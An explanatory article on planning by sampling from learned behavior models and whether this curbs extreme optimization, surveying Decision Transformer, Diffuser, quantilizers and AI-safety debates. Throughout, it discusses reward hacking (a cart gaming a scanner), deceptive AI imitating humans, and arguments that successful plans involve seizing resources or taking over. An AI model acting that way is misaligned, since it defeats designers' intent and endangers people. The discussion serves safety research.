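# Does planning by sampling from learned behavior models limit extreme optimization?

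## How an agent can plan by sampling from a model of behavior

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting where they would lead. A robot that has to cross a room can predict the outcomes of thousands of routes and take the one with the best predicted score. Searching more routes gives better results if the predictions and scores are right, but if either is wrong for some routes, it also makes the robot more likely to find and choose a route whose score is mistakenly high.

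Since 2021, researchers have developed another way to plan. They train a generative model, which produces outputs resembling its training data, on recordings of behavior, and the agent samples its plans from that model. Some argue that such an agent stays close to what the demonstrators did and so avoids the strange, extreme plans that an unrestricted search finds. Others argue that hardly anyone wants an agent that behaves only as well as average, and that the methods for getting better-than-average plans from the model reintroduce that search.

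### Planning by search

A cart that carries parcels around a warehouse is, at each moment, in some state (its position, speed and load). It takes an action (a command to the motors) and receives a numerical reward. For example, it might earn one point whenever the scanner at the delivery desk reads a parcel. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions, and sometimes rewards, over a stretch of time. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, so a trip on which the scanner reads four parcels has a return of 4. (Many methods discount later rewards a little.) Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents can learn to earn high returns. In offline reinforcement learning, the setting for most of the work on sampled plans, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and cannot practice.

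An ordinary planner relies on a dynamics model, usually a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, runs the model forward, adds up the predicted rewards, and adjusts the sequence to raise the total. Engineers call this trajectory optimization. Usually the agent carries out only the first action, observes the new state, and plans again, which corrects some of the model's mistakes before they accumulate.

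The optimizer works on the predicted total, which may differ from the real one. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) showed this problem on a simulated chemical reactor in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They trained a network on records of conventional controllers running the process, then had an optimizer plan the valve settings for raising output from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The plan switched the valves abruptly, the process departed widely from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its 300 kPa limit. They wrote, "Planning is effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". An adversarial attack is an input tuned to make a network give a wrong answer with confidence.

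Better models have not removed the problem. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners that use publicly released world models, which are dynamics models that predict the future as a summary of what a camera would see. In one task, the planner must steer an agent through a door in a wall to the place shown in a goal picture. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, samples 300 more that resemble those 30, and so on for 30 rounds. The researchers executed the plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% of 148 problems after round 11, then fell to 39% after round 30 and to 28% when they extended the search to 60 rounds, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

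They traced this to the training data for the task, in which the agent in the pictures moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels record a move of one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, so the search settled on actions that were too large. This hardly mattered in the early rounds. At round 10, on average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, and the planner was choosing mostly on the model's error. When the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the model, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

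Forbidding actions outside the range in the training data helped on the wall task but did not change the failure rate on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Nearly all the actions in the cube task were already within that range, and the problem was the order in which the plan combined them. The damage also varied widely across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Six lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved at some point in the search, and the worst lost 68%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) explains the general cause. Nothing keeps the optimized action sequences close to the kind of behavior in the training data, so they lead the model into states that were rare or absent in training, where its predictions are poor.

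### Drawing the plan from recorded behavior instead

If the trouble comes from sequences unlike any in the data, one response is to model the sequences themselves. A *behavior model* is a generative model trained to reproduce the trajectories in a dataset of recorded behavior. A dynamics model predicts what happens if a cart turns left at a given point, while a behavior model also captures how often the recorded carts turned left there and what they did next. Its *base distribution* is the distribution of plans it generates without being steered toward reward. If half the recorded carts passed a certain pillar on the left and half on the right, a well-trained model will generate both kinds of plan about equally often.

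Two papers started most of the current work. The earlier one, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), trained a transformer, the network design behind large language models, on trajectories instead of text. Each trajectory was written as a repeating series of three items: the return still to come in that recording, the state, and the action. During training, the network receives the series up to a given state and learns to predict the action that followed. The training does not favor good actions. Recordings of failure are useful too, because they show which actions go with a low return.

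To use the trained network, the designers enter the return they want. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Chen and colleagues chose 3,600, a figure based on expert performance. The network receives this target and the robot's starting state, and outputs an action. The simulator carries out the action and returns a new state and a reward, say 3. The program subtracts the reward from the target, leaving 3,597, and adds the new target and state to the series. The network then outputs the next action. This repeats until the episode ends, with the network receiving the latest 20 time steps each time.

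A decision transformer produces one action at a time, and the world supplies the states, so it does not lay out a complete plan in advance. For robots with continuous controls, Chen and colleagues trained it to minimize squared error, so it outputs an estimate of the average recorded action for that situation and target rather than a sample.

The other founding paper does generate whole plans. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced Diffuser, which uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The designers take recorded trajectories, add random noise to them in varying amounts, and train a network to estimate the noise. A network that can do this can also start from nothing but noise and remove it little by little until a new trajectory is left. Diffuser treats a plan as a table with one column per time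 step, each column holding a state and an action. In the robot-locomotion experiments the table had 32 columns and the network took 20 rounds to clean it. One planning cycle looks like this:

1. The agent observes its current state, and the program fills the whole table with random numbers.
2. The network removes a little noise from every column at once, the distant future along with the next moment.
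3. The program overwrites the state in the first column with the agent's actual state, so that the plan begins where the agent is.
4. After 20 rounds of steps 2 and 3 the table holds a finished plan. The agent carries out its first action, and the cycle begins again.

For mazes, Janner and colleagues also fixed the final state at the goal and had the network fill in the route from start to goal, much as an image editor fills a hole in a photograph. In the mazes, the agent followed the whole plan without replanning.

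A plan made this way need not copy any recording. Each round of cleaning only makes neighboring time steps fit one another, and the whole plan becomes coherent over many rounds. When Janner and colleagues trained a model solely on straight-line paths, it could produce V-shaped ones by joining two lines where they cross. Chen and colleagues found similar behavior in a toy problem, where they trained a model on random walks over a network of 20 points and had it generate short paths to a goal. Of these paths, 15.8% appeared nowhere in the data and were joined from pieces of different walks. The methods are useful largely because of this joining, or stitching, but it also means that every part of a plan can be close to the recorded behavior while the plan as a whole is unprecedented.

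Janner and colleagues also used Diffuser as a plain dynamics model inside a conventional optimizer. The combination performed no better than random, although the same model was useful when they sampled plans from it.

Newer systems mostly change the generator. Diffusion planners and policies are slow, often needing between 5 and 100 runs of the network for each action. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes a fast-growing family of methods that replace gradual denoising with a smoother path that needs fewer steps. The question of how steering changes the base distribution also applies to these methods.

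### Getting more than average behavior

A sample taken directly from a behavior model is about as good as the recorded behavior the model learned from, which is often not very good. Designers have three ways to get better samples.

*Conditioning* means sampling plans of a specified kind from the model. For example, a decision transformer takes a target return as an input. A diffusion model can also be conditioned on the desired return, using a technique called classifier-free guidance.

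In this article, *guidance* means adjusting a plan while it is being sampled. At each denoising step, a separate network estimates the return of the unfinished plan, and the program shifts the plan slightly in the direction that raises the estimate.

*Selection*, or best of N, leaves the sampling unchanged. The program draws N plans, and the agent acts on the one that scores highest. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) recommended this approach in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* after training and evaluating more than 6,000 diffusion models.

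Guidance and selection both need a way to score plans, usually a *critic*, which is a learned estimate of future reward. Given a plan in which the cart approaches the desk with two parcels aboard, a good critic would output a number near 2. In the 2025 study, the critic learned from the same recordings as the planner. It was trained to predict the returns that followed stretches of recorded states, so it had no training examples for plans unlike anything recorded.

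The *proxy reward* is the score that guides the planner, whether it comes from a critic or a written rule. *True utility* is how good the plan is by the designers' standard. For the cart, the proxy is the number of times the scanner reads a parcel, and the true utility is roughly the number of parcels that customers receive intact. The two rise and fall together on ordinary trips, which is why someone chose the proxy.

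Two quantities measure how far steering has moved the planner from the recorded behavior. The *density ratio* of a single plan is how many times more likely the plan is after steering than before. For the planner as a whole, the usual measure is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the plans that the steered planner produces.

KL(steered ‖ base) = Σ P_steered(plan) × ln [ P_steered(plan) / P_base(plan) ]

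The divergence is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. In the earlier example, carts pass the pillar on either side equally often. If steering makes the cart pass on the left 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the cart always passes on the left, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the planner always picks one particular plan that the behavior model would produce once in a million draws, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. Many offline methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training to penalize departures from the recorded behavior.

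### What counts as extreme, and two ways for a plan to fail

Extreme optimization here means producing a plan that scores very high on the proxy, is very unlikely under the recorded behavior, and may be bad by true utility. For example, the cart could stop at the desk and pass one parcel under the scanner four hundred times. The return would be 400, but no recorded cart ever did this, and the customers would get nothing. An unlikely plan isn't necessarily bad. The short paths that Chen and colleagues' model put together from random walks were also unlikely under the data, and they were better than the walks in the data. The scanner plan is bad because its high score comes from the gap between the proxy and what the designers wanted.

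People often confuse this with a different failure, in which the plan cannot be carried out. For example, the cart's plan might show it on one side of a shelf at one moment and on the other side at the next. The critic may score this plan highly because it is quick, but no motor commands can produce it. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, studied this failure in planners that select among candidate plans. In these planners the critic must both find valuable plans and reject impossible ones, and they argue that designers should separate the two tasks. Their method trains a second network to predict how states follow from actions, and drops the candidates whose first few steps disagree most with its predictions. It then chooses among the remaining plans by combining each plan's disagreement with its score from the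 critic.

Such a check would catch the cart that jumps through a shelf. It would probably pass the cart at the scanner, because each movement there is ordinary and leads to the state the plan predicts. The failures in the reactor and at the wall also came from infeasible plans, since the planner was pursuing the right goal but the predicted future did not happen. Evidence that sampled plans are more realistic than optimized ones is therefore good evidence about infeasible plans, but only indirect evidence about plans that work and do something unwanted.

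Most experiments on these planners use the benchmark *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still calls the default for offline reinforcement learning. Its tasks include steering a ball or a four-legged robot through mazes, making simulated robots such as Hopper run, and using a robot arm in a kitchen to open a microwave or move a kettle. Each task comes with recordings to learn from and a simulator for testing. Scores run roughly from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert. Humans provided the kitchen demonstrations, but a programmed controller generated the maze trips, and partly trained agents generated much of the running.

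D4RL is a limited test of whether this kind of planning curbs extreme optimization, because it scores planners by the simulator's own reward and so treats that reward as the true utility. A planner loses points if its plans are infeasible or if its critic mispredicts the reward they will earn. But if the reward were a poor statement of what somebody wanted, as with the cart and its scanner, a planner that fully exploited the mistake would get a high score.

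## The case that such planners stay conservative

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Sam Marks, 2022) is the fullest early statement of the optimistic view. Marks described his reasons as somewhere between "suggestive argument sketches" and attempts to justify an intuition, and he wanted experiments to test them.

Marks compared two ways to get a picture of a cat. The first is to take a classifier, a network that scores how cat-like an image is, and adjust the pixels until the score is as high as possible. This produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that the classifier confidently labels a cat. The second is to ask an image generator, trained on captioned pictures, for an image that would carry the caption "cat", which produces a normal cat. Marks expected agents to differ in the same way. He thought an agent that optimizes the world for a utility function would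 produce a very weird world, and that people would prefer a normal-looking one that also scores well.

The second kind of agent is a model of human behavior, conditioned on a high reward. For example, a decision transformer trained on human games of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, would play like a person who gets high scores.

The analogy is a little generous, because cats are among the most common things in an image generator's training data, while plans with a very high return may be among the rarest in a robot's. The analogy works best when designers ask for a return that the demonstrators often reached.

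### What the agent picks up from demonstrations

Marks argued that demonstrations can pass on values that the reward leaves out. Suppose designers reward an agent for cleaning a room but forget to mention the vases. A planner that searches for the highest reward isn't penalized for breaking them. But the people who recorded the demonstrations knew that nobody likes a broken vase, so they didn't break any. A model trained on those recordings is unlikely to propose a plan that breaks a vase, whatever reward the designers use to steer it.

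He applied the same reasoning to deception, resisting shutdown, and reward hacking, which is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, as the warehouse cart does when it passes one parcel under the scanner four hundred times. If the demonstrators never did these things, such behaviors are off-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), and the model should give them a very low probability.

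Marks acknowledged that some of the benefits do not depend on generative modeling. Other imitation methods also learn the demonstrators' care around vases, and other offline methods also avoid the breakages caused by an agent learning through trial and error. The more distinctive advantage of generative modeling is that it makes new behavior of any kind unlikely, but that includes new behavior people would welcome. Marks expected these agents to get stuck near the top of human ability on nearly all tasks. He proposed repeatedly retraining the agent on its own plans, which gradually changes which behavior the model makes likely.

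The argument about vases also depends on the demonstrators caring about vases. Partly trained agents generated much of D4RL's running data, and a model of those agents has no human values to learn.

Marks raised several doubts himself, including that a model may behave strangely in a strange situation. Against this he cited the image generator DALL-E 2, which still produced normal-looking pictures when given gibberish, and the language model GPT-3, which tried to continue nonsense with normal text. He took this as weak evidence that agents in unfamiliar situations would at least act predictably and safely, even if not competently. It is weak partly because a normal action, unlike a normal picture, can do harm in the wrong situation. For example, carts normally drive straight ahead, but a cart that did so at the top of a staircase would fall. A commenter on the essay similarly objected that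 if the agent accidentally gets closer to a vase than any demonstrator did, it has no examples of what to do there and may do anything. Marks agreed that this was still a problem.

He also worried that bad behavior might differ little from good behavior. If an agent that deceives its operators takes the same actions as an honest one nearly all the time, a model can imitate honest people quite accurately and still deceive. A cart that drops a parcel and reports it as delivered differs by only one message from a cart that reports the drop. The argument is therefore stronger for harms that require a long run of unusual actions, such as the trick at the scanner, than for harms that require only one.

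### Three ways to ask for a high reward

The amount of protection that remains after steering depends on how the designers specify the return they want. They can name a fixed return they would be happy with, say 100. Marks compared this to a satisficer, an agent that settles for any outcome that is good enough.

They can instead target a percentile of the returns seen so far, such as the 95th. He was most excited about this version. It implements a quantilizer, an agent that ranks the base distribution by reward and picks at random from the top fraction.

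They can also use exponential weighting, which multiplies the probability of each plan by the exponential of its reward. A decision transformer that also predicts returns can do this in two steps. The program first picks a return at random, with the model's probability for each return R multiplied by exp(R) so that high returns come up more often. It then uses the model to generate a plan conditioned on that return. This gives the same distribution as maximizing reward minus the KL divergence from the behavior model. Marks trusted this version least and wrote that it "feels much more like an optimizer", because a plan with a very high reward becomes likely even if it is very rare in the data.

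The cart example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose ordinary trips have a return of about 4, the scanner trick has one of 400, and the behavior model would produce the trick once in a trillion plans.

- If the designers ask for a return of 4, the trick does not qualify.
- If they ask for the top 5% of plans, the trick qualifies, but so do the best ordinary trips. Its probability rises at most twentyfold, to one in 50 billion.
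- If they use exponential weighting, the trick gains on an ordinary trip by a factor of e^396, or about 10^172, and the planner chooses it practically every time. Dividing all the rewards by ten still leaves a factor of about 10^17, which easily outweighs odds of a trillion to one.

Charlie Steiner's *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* (2022) reached a similar view about language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce text that gets the highest possible score from human raters, even if that means exploiting their biases. A model conditioned on a high score that people still regularly get will exploit those biases less. Some exploitation remains, and Steiner thought it would increase as the score became more extreme. He was less sure that conditioning would help agents that act in the world.

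*Quantilizers and Generative Models* is more skeptical. It agrees that conditioning a generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer, but argues that any power the quantilizer gains over the underlying model brings more danger. That is a good reason not to expect conditioning to make a behavior model safer. Marks's comparison, though, was with an agent that searches without restriction. A quantilizer can still be safer than such an agent, as long as the base distribution is mostly safe and the designers do not have to filter it very hard.

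Benjamin Kolb, in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a proposal for a 2025 research project, works out the percentile version in more detail. The designers choose a threshold β, and the agent samples from the plans whose return is at least β:

p(plan | return ≥ β)

If β is the highest return that the base distribution can produce, this amounts to ordinary maximization. Lowering β makes the plans more typical. A sharp threshold is awkward for learning algorithms, so Kolb smooths it. Unlike exponential weighting, the smoothed threshold in effect caps the return at β. A plan gains by getting closer to the threshold but almost nothing by going far past it, so a return of 400 counts for hardly more than one just above β.

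The proposal assumes that most plans from the base distribution are harmless and that the return measures their value well. Kolb also warns about environments with randomness. An agent doesn't control chance events, so it can take the wrong risks if it acts as though a good outcome were guaranteed.

### Searching for an answer or learning from past answers

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how a system uses its computing power. It distinguishes *direct* optimizers, which search for the best answer each time they meet a problem, from *amortized* optimizers, which learn from a collection of problems and solutions and apply what they learned to new problems. The term comes from amortized inference in statistics, where training takes a lot of computation but is spread over many later uses that each take little.

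Direct: plan = the option with the highest reward in the present situation

Amortized: plan = f(present situation), where f is the function that best fits past pairs of situations and solutions

A chess program that searches through possible moves is a direct optimizer. It needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, and with enough computing power its play can depart without limit from anything it did before. An amortized chess player would have to train on millions of games. Its play in an unfamiliar position depends on how well its network generalizes, and Millidge thought that current networks could not generalize accurately very far from their training data.

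Direct and amortized optimizers differ most when computing power is unlimited. The direct optimizer finds the best possible solution, while the amortized optimizer matches the distribution of solutions in its data exactly and can't improve further with more computing power. Millidge illustrated this by imagining a request to a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contains no such book, so a better model would only be better at imitating present-day people guessing its contents, which is less useful than the real textbook.

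He therefore argued that if the data give no significant probability to unsafe outcomes, more computing power and better algorithms should make an amortized system safer, because it will match the data more closely. The main danger is then misgeneralization, in which the model gives dangerous behavior more probability than the data do. He also expected returns on extra computing power to diminish predictably, so that developers could characterize a system's behavior in new situations before deploying it.

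One reader of the essay doubted that the known scaling laws, which describe performance on data like the training data, could predict behavior on other data. Another pointed out that reinforcement learning developers often use extra computing power to gather more experience. The dataset then grows until it includes the strategies that a direct optimizer would have found, and a model that fits it perfectly will reproduce them. The claim about scale is therefore strongest when the dataset is fixed. A third reader objected that making safety depend on data quality does not solve the problem, since almost any problem is easy with the right dataset.

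Later work on language models has taken up the idea of making the data safe. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* recommends training a model from the start on many clearly marked examples of good behavior and then prompting it for that behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how much the data matter by training a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the text about AI systems, and measuring how each model behaved when asked to act as a particular character. It concluded that writing about AI can make models behave worse or better. This supports Millidge's emphasis on the dataset, but it also shows that making the dataset safe is hard, because stories about misbehaving machines can affect a model even though their human writers did nothing wrong.

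Millidge thought the most likely design for real systems was a mostly amortized mixture, though he was very uncertain. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo already worked this way. A trained network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to choose a move. He thought people were mixtures too, acting mostly out of habit and planning deliberately when a problem is new and important.

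Many of the planners in this article also combine amortized and direct optimization. The behavior model that generates the plans is amortized. Picking the best of N plans with a critic is direct optimization, as a commenter noted of the same procedure in language models, because the program uses computing power to search for a high score each time it plans. Millidge's argument therefore applies to the plans the model generates, and much less to the choice among them.

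### Whether the learned model could contain a search

The argument also assumes that the learned function does not run its own search. Millidge warned in a postscript that the best way to predict the solution to some problems may be to solve them, so training might produce a direct optimizer inside the network, and developers would then overestimate how safe their system is. He thought this was fairly hard for the networks of the time, because search takes many repeated steps and those networks had a fixed number of layers. It becomes easier when a network can read its own earlier output, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. Diffusion planners also feed their output back in at every denoising step. They are trained to remove noise, not to raise a score, so this is not a search for reward, but it does make the fixed number of layers less reassuring.

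Marks had considered a milder case, in which a model imitates people by planning three steps ahead in a humanlike model of the world. A small change might make it plan four steps ahead, but he did not expect its behavior to look very strange. When a commenter argued that large models plan implicitly and would use that planning to pursue reward, he replied that a model asked for reward R learns to behave like past episodes that got R, rather than to maximize its chance of getting R. If it plans internally, it should therefore be planning to do what is typical for that reward, which is a problem only if many episodes with that reward contain bad behavior.

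Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most detailed defense of this position in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. They also answer six arguments that a good imitator would cause human extinction. Most of these arguments involve a hidden part of the system taking over.

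According to one of the six arguments, a model that can imitate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and this inner planner will find it useful to seize control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only computes an answer from the goal and available actions it is given. If the model imitates a person who wants to manufacture computers and works out which emails to send, no computers get made unless something sends the emails. Human planning is also "a bit lazy", and a model can predict it without simulating a more ruthless kind.

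Another of the six concerns a hidden agent that imitates people during training and pursues its own goals later. During training, such an agent would only need to approve the output of the part that imitates people, which a much simpler mechanism could do. Training should therefore gradually remove the agent. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network.

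Their conclusion concerns only human extinction, so it doesn't rule out sampled plans that are extreme and harmful but come nowhere near causing it. It also applies only to systems that imitate people well and don't steer toward reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a reward-seeking agent close to a learned imitator is not a reliable safeguard.

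Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, predicts that artificial superintelligence will by default be callous and willing to lie and steal. But he agrees that systems that learn by imitation are not like this by default, because the people they imitate are not. He expects developers to go beyond imitation because inventing whole new sciences and industries without human help, he argues, requires a system that searches for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks the market for such systems is so large that developers will keep working until they have one.

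## The case that asking for success removes the safety

The optimistic case is strongest when designers ask for returns that the demonstrators often reached. Its critics consider what happens when designers ask for a result that no demonstrator ever achieved. They argue that most plans that would achieve such a result are dangerous, so a planner that keeps only successful plans will tend to pick a dangerous one, even if it samples them from a model of harmless people.

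### Danger in the plan rather than the planner

The argument goes back to a written debate in September 2021 between Ngo and Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky imagined a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The device has no mind or desires, but its outputs could still be lethal, because whether killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips depends on the world and not on the device. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans the way the visual cortex recognizes objects, without pursuing any outcome. Yudkowsky replied that the pursuit is in the plan itself, since a plan is a path to a particular result no matter what produced it.

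Part of the appeal of a behavior model is that it only predicts what comes next in a recording. If Yudkowsky is right, that provides little safety once someone carries out its plans. He allowed that a planner built to solve only hypothetical problems would be somewhat less dangerous, but it would become dangerous as soon as someone gave it the actual situation. Diffuser is designed to start every plan from the agent's actual state.

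Rob Bensinger turned the idea into a thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Take every plan that anyone could write in a formal language, weight the plans by length, and draw one at random. All you know about it is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a human brain). Bensinger expected that executing this plan would, with very high probability, kill everyone. He gave three reasons:

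1. The goal is so hard that reaching it usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. This is true for almost any goal, so researchers call such steps convergent instrumental strategies.
3. Human bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight they need, are resources. People are also a potential threat, since they could build a rival AI.

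He made the claim about the vast majority of successful plans, not all of them. He thought the claim sounded wrong to most people because nearly every impressive plan they have seen came from a human, and humans' values and ways of thinking largely overlap.

A planner conditioned on a high return performs the same operation as this thought experiment:

p(plan | success) = p(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success)

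The term p(plan) is the probability of drawing the plan before filtering for success. In Bensinger's version, this probability depends on the plan's length, while in a sampled planner it comes from the behavior model.

The warehouse cart shows how filtering can make an unwanted plan likely even if the behavior model almost never produces it. Suppose, as before, that the model would produce the scanner trick, with its return of 400, once in a trillion plans, and that it would produce an honest plan with the same return once in a quadrillion. If the designers ask for a return of 400, the filter removes every plan with a different return, and the planner chooses the trick 99.9% of the time. The trick's rarity doesn't prevent this, because honest plans with that return are rarer still.

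### Which distribution the plans come from

The danger therefore depends on how common harmful plans are among the successful ones in the distribution being sampled. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made this point central to his reply to Bensinger. He argued that human brains also came from search processes, first evolution and then learning, yet human plans do not look like random draws from the space of writable plans. He added that one can describe any training process as random sampling from some distribution. Bensinger's conclusion requires a reason to think that weighting plans by length describes what neural networks learn, and describes it better than it describes what people learn.

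Another commenter answered that it is enough for the two distributions to differ, because a network with some arbitrary other bias is unlikely to come up with the plans people would. Pope replied that people's biases also differ without making them all enemies, and that training on human data gives networks at least somewhat human-like tendencies. Someone else proposed restating Bensinger's argument without random plans. In this version, human plans have distinctive features that come from human biology and culture. Large networks lack that background, so their plans should differ from ours much more than any two people's plans differ. This commenter saw the huge amount of human training data as a reason for hope, but wanted a careful argument that it was enough.

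Bensinger wrote that a system trained to imitate people does not have to be human to model them, just as a system does not have to be a cloud to model clouds. If such a system could do something as hard as inventing brain emulation, he expected it to be an alien optimization process that happens to be good at imitation. He wasn't sure that systems like GPT could do something that hard. In a footnote, he granted that neither random plans nor human plans are a particularly good approximation of what machine learning produces.

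In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the origins of instrumental convergence, objects to the idea that danger lies in the space of plans. Instrumental convergence means that most goals give an AI a reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. Turner distinguishes this from Bensinger's claim that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal are dangerous, which he calls success-conditioned convergence. He argues that "most" requires a distribution over plans, and that choosing that distribution already assumes something about how the AI selects plans.

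Turner agrees that the world determines which options exist and what an AI must give up to choose them. He uses the term "alignment tax" for the chance of success that an AI gives up by considering only safe plans. If a task has no safe solution, the danger does come from the task, but if safe solutions are easy to find, any danger comes from how the AI chooses. For the cart, a return of 4 has no alignment tax because ordinary trips reach it, while a return of 400 may have a very large one.

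A commenter defended Bensinger with an analogy to two equal containers of gas joined by a sliding door. Someone could in principle move the door so quickly and precisely that more than 55% of the particles ended up on one side, but nobody will manage it in practice. A good first explanation is that very few arrangements are that uneven. The scarcity of safe plans could similarly explain why real attempts go badly, even though a safer distribution is possible in principle. The commenter took no firm position on whether AI is like the gas.

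Training moves a behavior model's probability onto the small set of plans that resemble the recordings, so the model is more like someone trying to control the door precisely than someone closing it at random. Where there are many recordings, weighting plans by length therefore describes the model poorly, and Pope's argument is stronger. But no recording shows anyone achieving a superhumanly ambitious goal, so what the model proposes when someone asks for one depends on how it generalizes. Pope's human-like tendencies and Bensinger's alien imitator are both predictions about how it will generalize.

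### The likeliest plan to work, or a plan that works

Another commenter doubted that lethal plans would dominate, even under Bensinger's weighting. A complete plan for taking over the world might be much longer than a modest plan that works reasonably often. If each extra bit of length halves a plan's weight, thirty extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a billion, while raising the chance of success from 50% to 99% only about doubles it. An AI that searched for the plan most likely to succeed would choose a lethal one, but the danger would then come from that search. An AI that stopped at the first plan that seemed good enough might choose a very different one.

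One counterargument is that very short plans may be dangerous in their own way. A reader pointed out that the shortest way to write down a very hard plan may be "run this program and do what it says", where the program is a powerful AI. Bensinger thought such plans fit his argument, since the result is just as bad however it comes about. The reader also thought that reasoning about such strange sets of plans mostly gives poor intuitions about how AI will turn out.

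A reader's comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), an essay that presents an earlier version of the plan-space argument, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of request. The reader imagined asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster at chess. A person given good moves could still make a mistake playing them, so the oracle instead suggests asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that his affair has been discovered and loses on purpose.

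A model trained on records of chess games and conditioned on a win would output good chess moves, because that is how the recorded winners won. It would not output blackmail more often just because blackmail is more reliable. This is an advantage of conditioning over maximizing, but it depends on the data containing many wins.

### How hard the task has to be

The same 2022 essay paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth about asking an oracle to cure cancer. Wentworth argued that most plans that would work involve gathering resources in ways that conflict with human values, because gathering resources is simpler to specify than human values. He objected to relying on people to read the plans and reject the bad ones, because good plans are so rare that finding one is the hard part, and a reader might also fail to recognize the bad ones. He thought people who suggest this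 precaution imagine that about half of any 100 plans would be reasonable.

Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. So the argument needs some account of how hard a task must be before it applies. Another reader suggested that safety depends on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo agreed but still wanted to know why the threshold should be at any particular level.

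One of those tasks is now done. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians verified all 17 million lines of the proof with several proof-checking programs, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. This fits Ngo's guess that such a task does not require a dangerous system. It is much weaker evidence about curing cancer or running a company, because a proof can be correct without changing anything in the world.

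### More capable means less typical

Adam Jermyn reached a similar conclusion in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* without making any claim about the space of all plans. He started with a language model trained on human text and asked it to describe how a good person would accomplish some task. A single sample from this model is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to contain a plan for taking over the world or a solution to a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because people rarely produce either. The reason for trusting the output was that it was typical, and filtering for solutions makes it less typical.

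Jermyn also worried about who the model would imitate. If the designers prompt it for an extremely capable person, it may imitate a biologist whose wonderful invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. If they draw many samples and keep the best, they may get a biologist more capable than anyone alive, an existing biologist on the best day of their career, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist.

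The likely author can change quickly as a problem gets harder, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a deceptive machine is the imagined author of one text in a million and would solve the problem half the time, while human authors would solve it one time in a million. The machine then accounts for about a third of the solutions. If the problem becomes a thousand times harder for people but no harder for the machine, the machine's share rises to 99.8%.

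Robot planners trained on mixed recordings should show a milder version of this. In D4RL's running data, asking for a high return mainly selects the more skilled of the partly trained agents. That is fine as long as those agents earned their returns the way the designers intended.

### What a large number of samples buys

Jermyn also thought that selection was expensive for what it achieves. To get a plan from roughly the top fraction q of the base distribution, a program can draw N = 1/q samples and return the best. Researchers often measure this kind of optimization in bits:

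bits of optimization = log₂ N = log₂(1/q)

Each additional bit of optimization halves the fraction of plans that are good enough, so it doubles the number of samples needed. A thousand samples give about 10 bits, and a million give only about 20. Jermyn doubted that drawing more samples could compete with using a bigger model and training it for longer.

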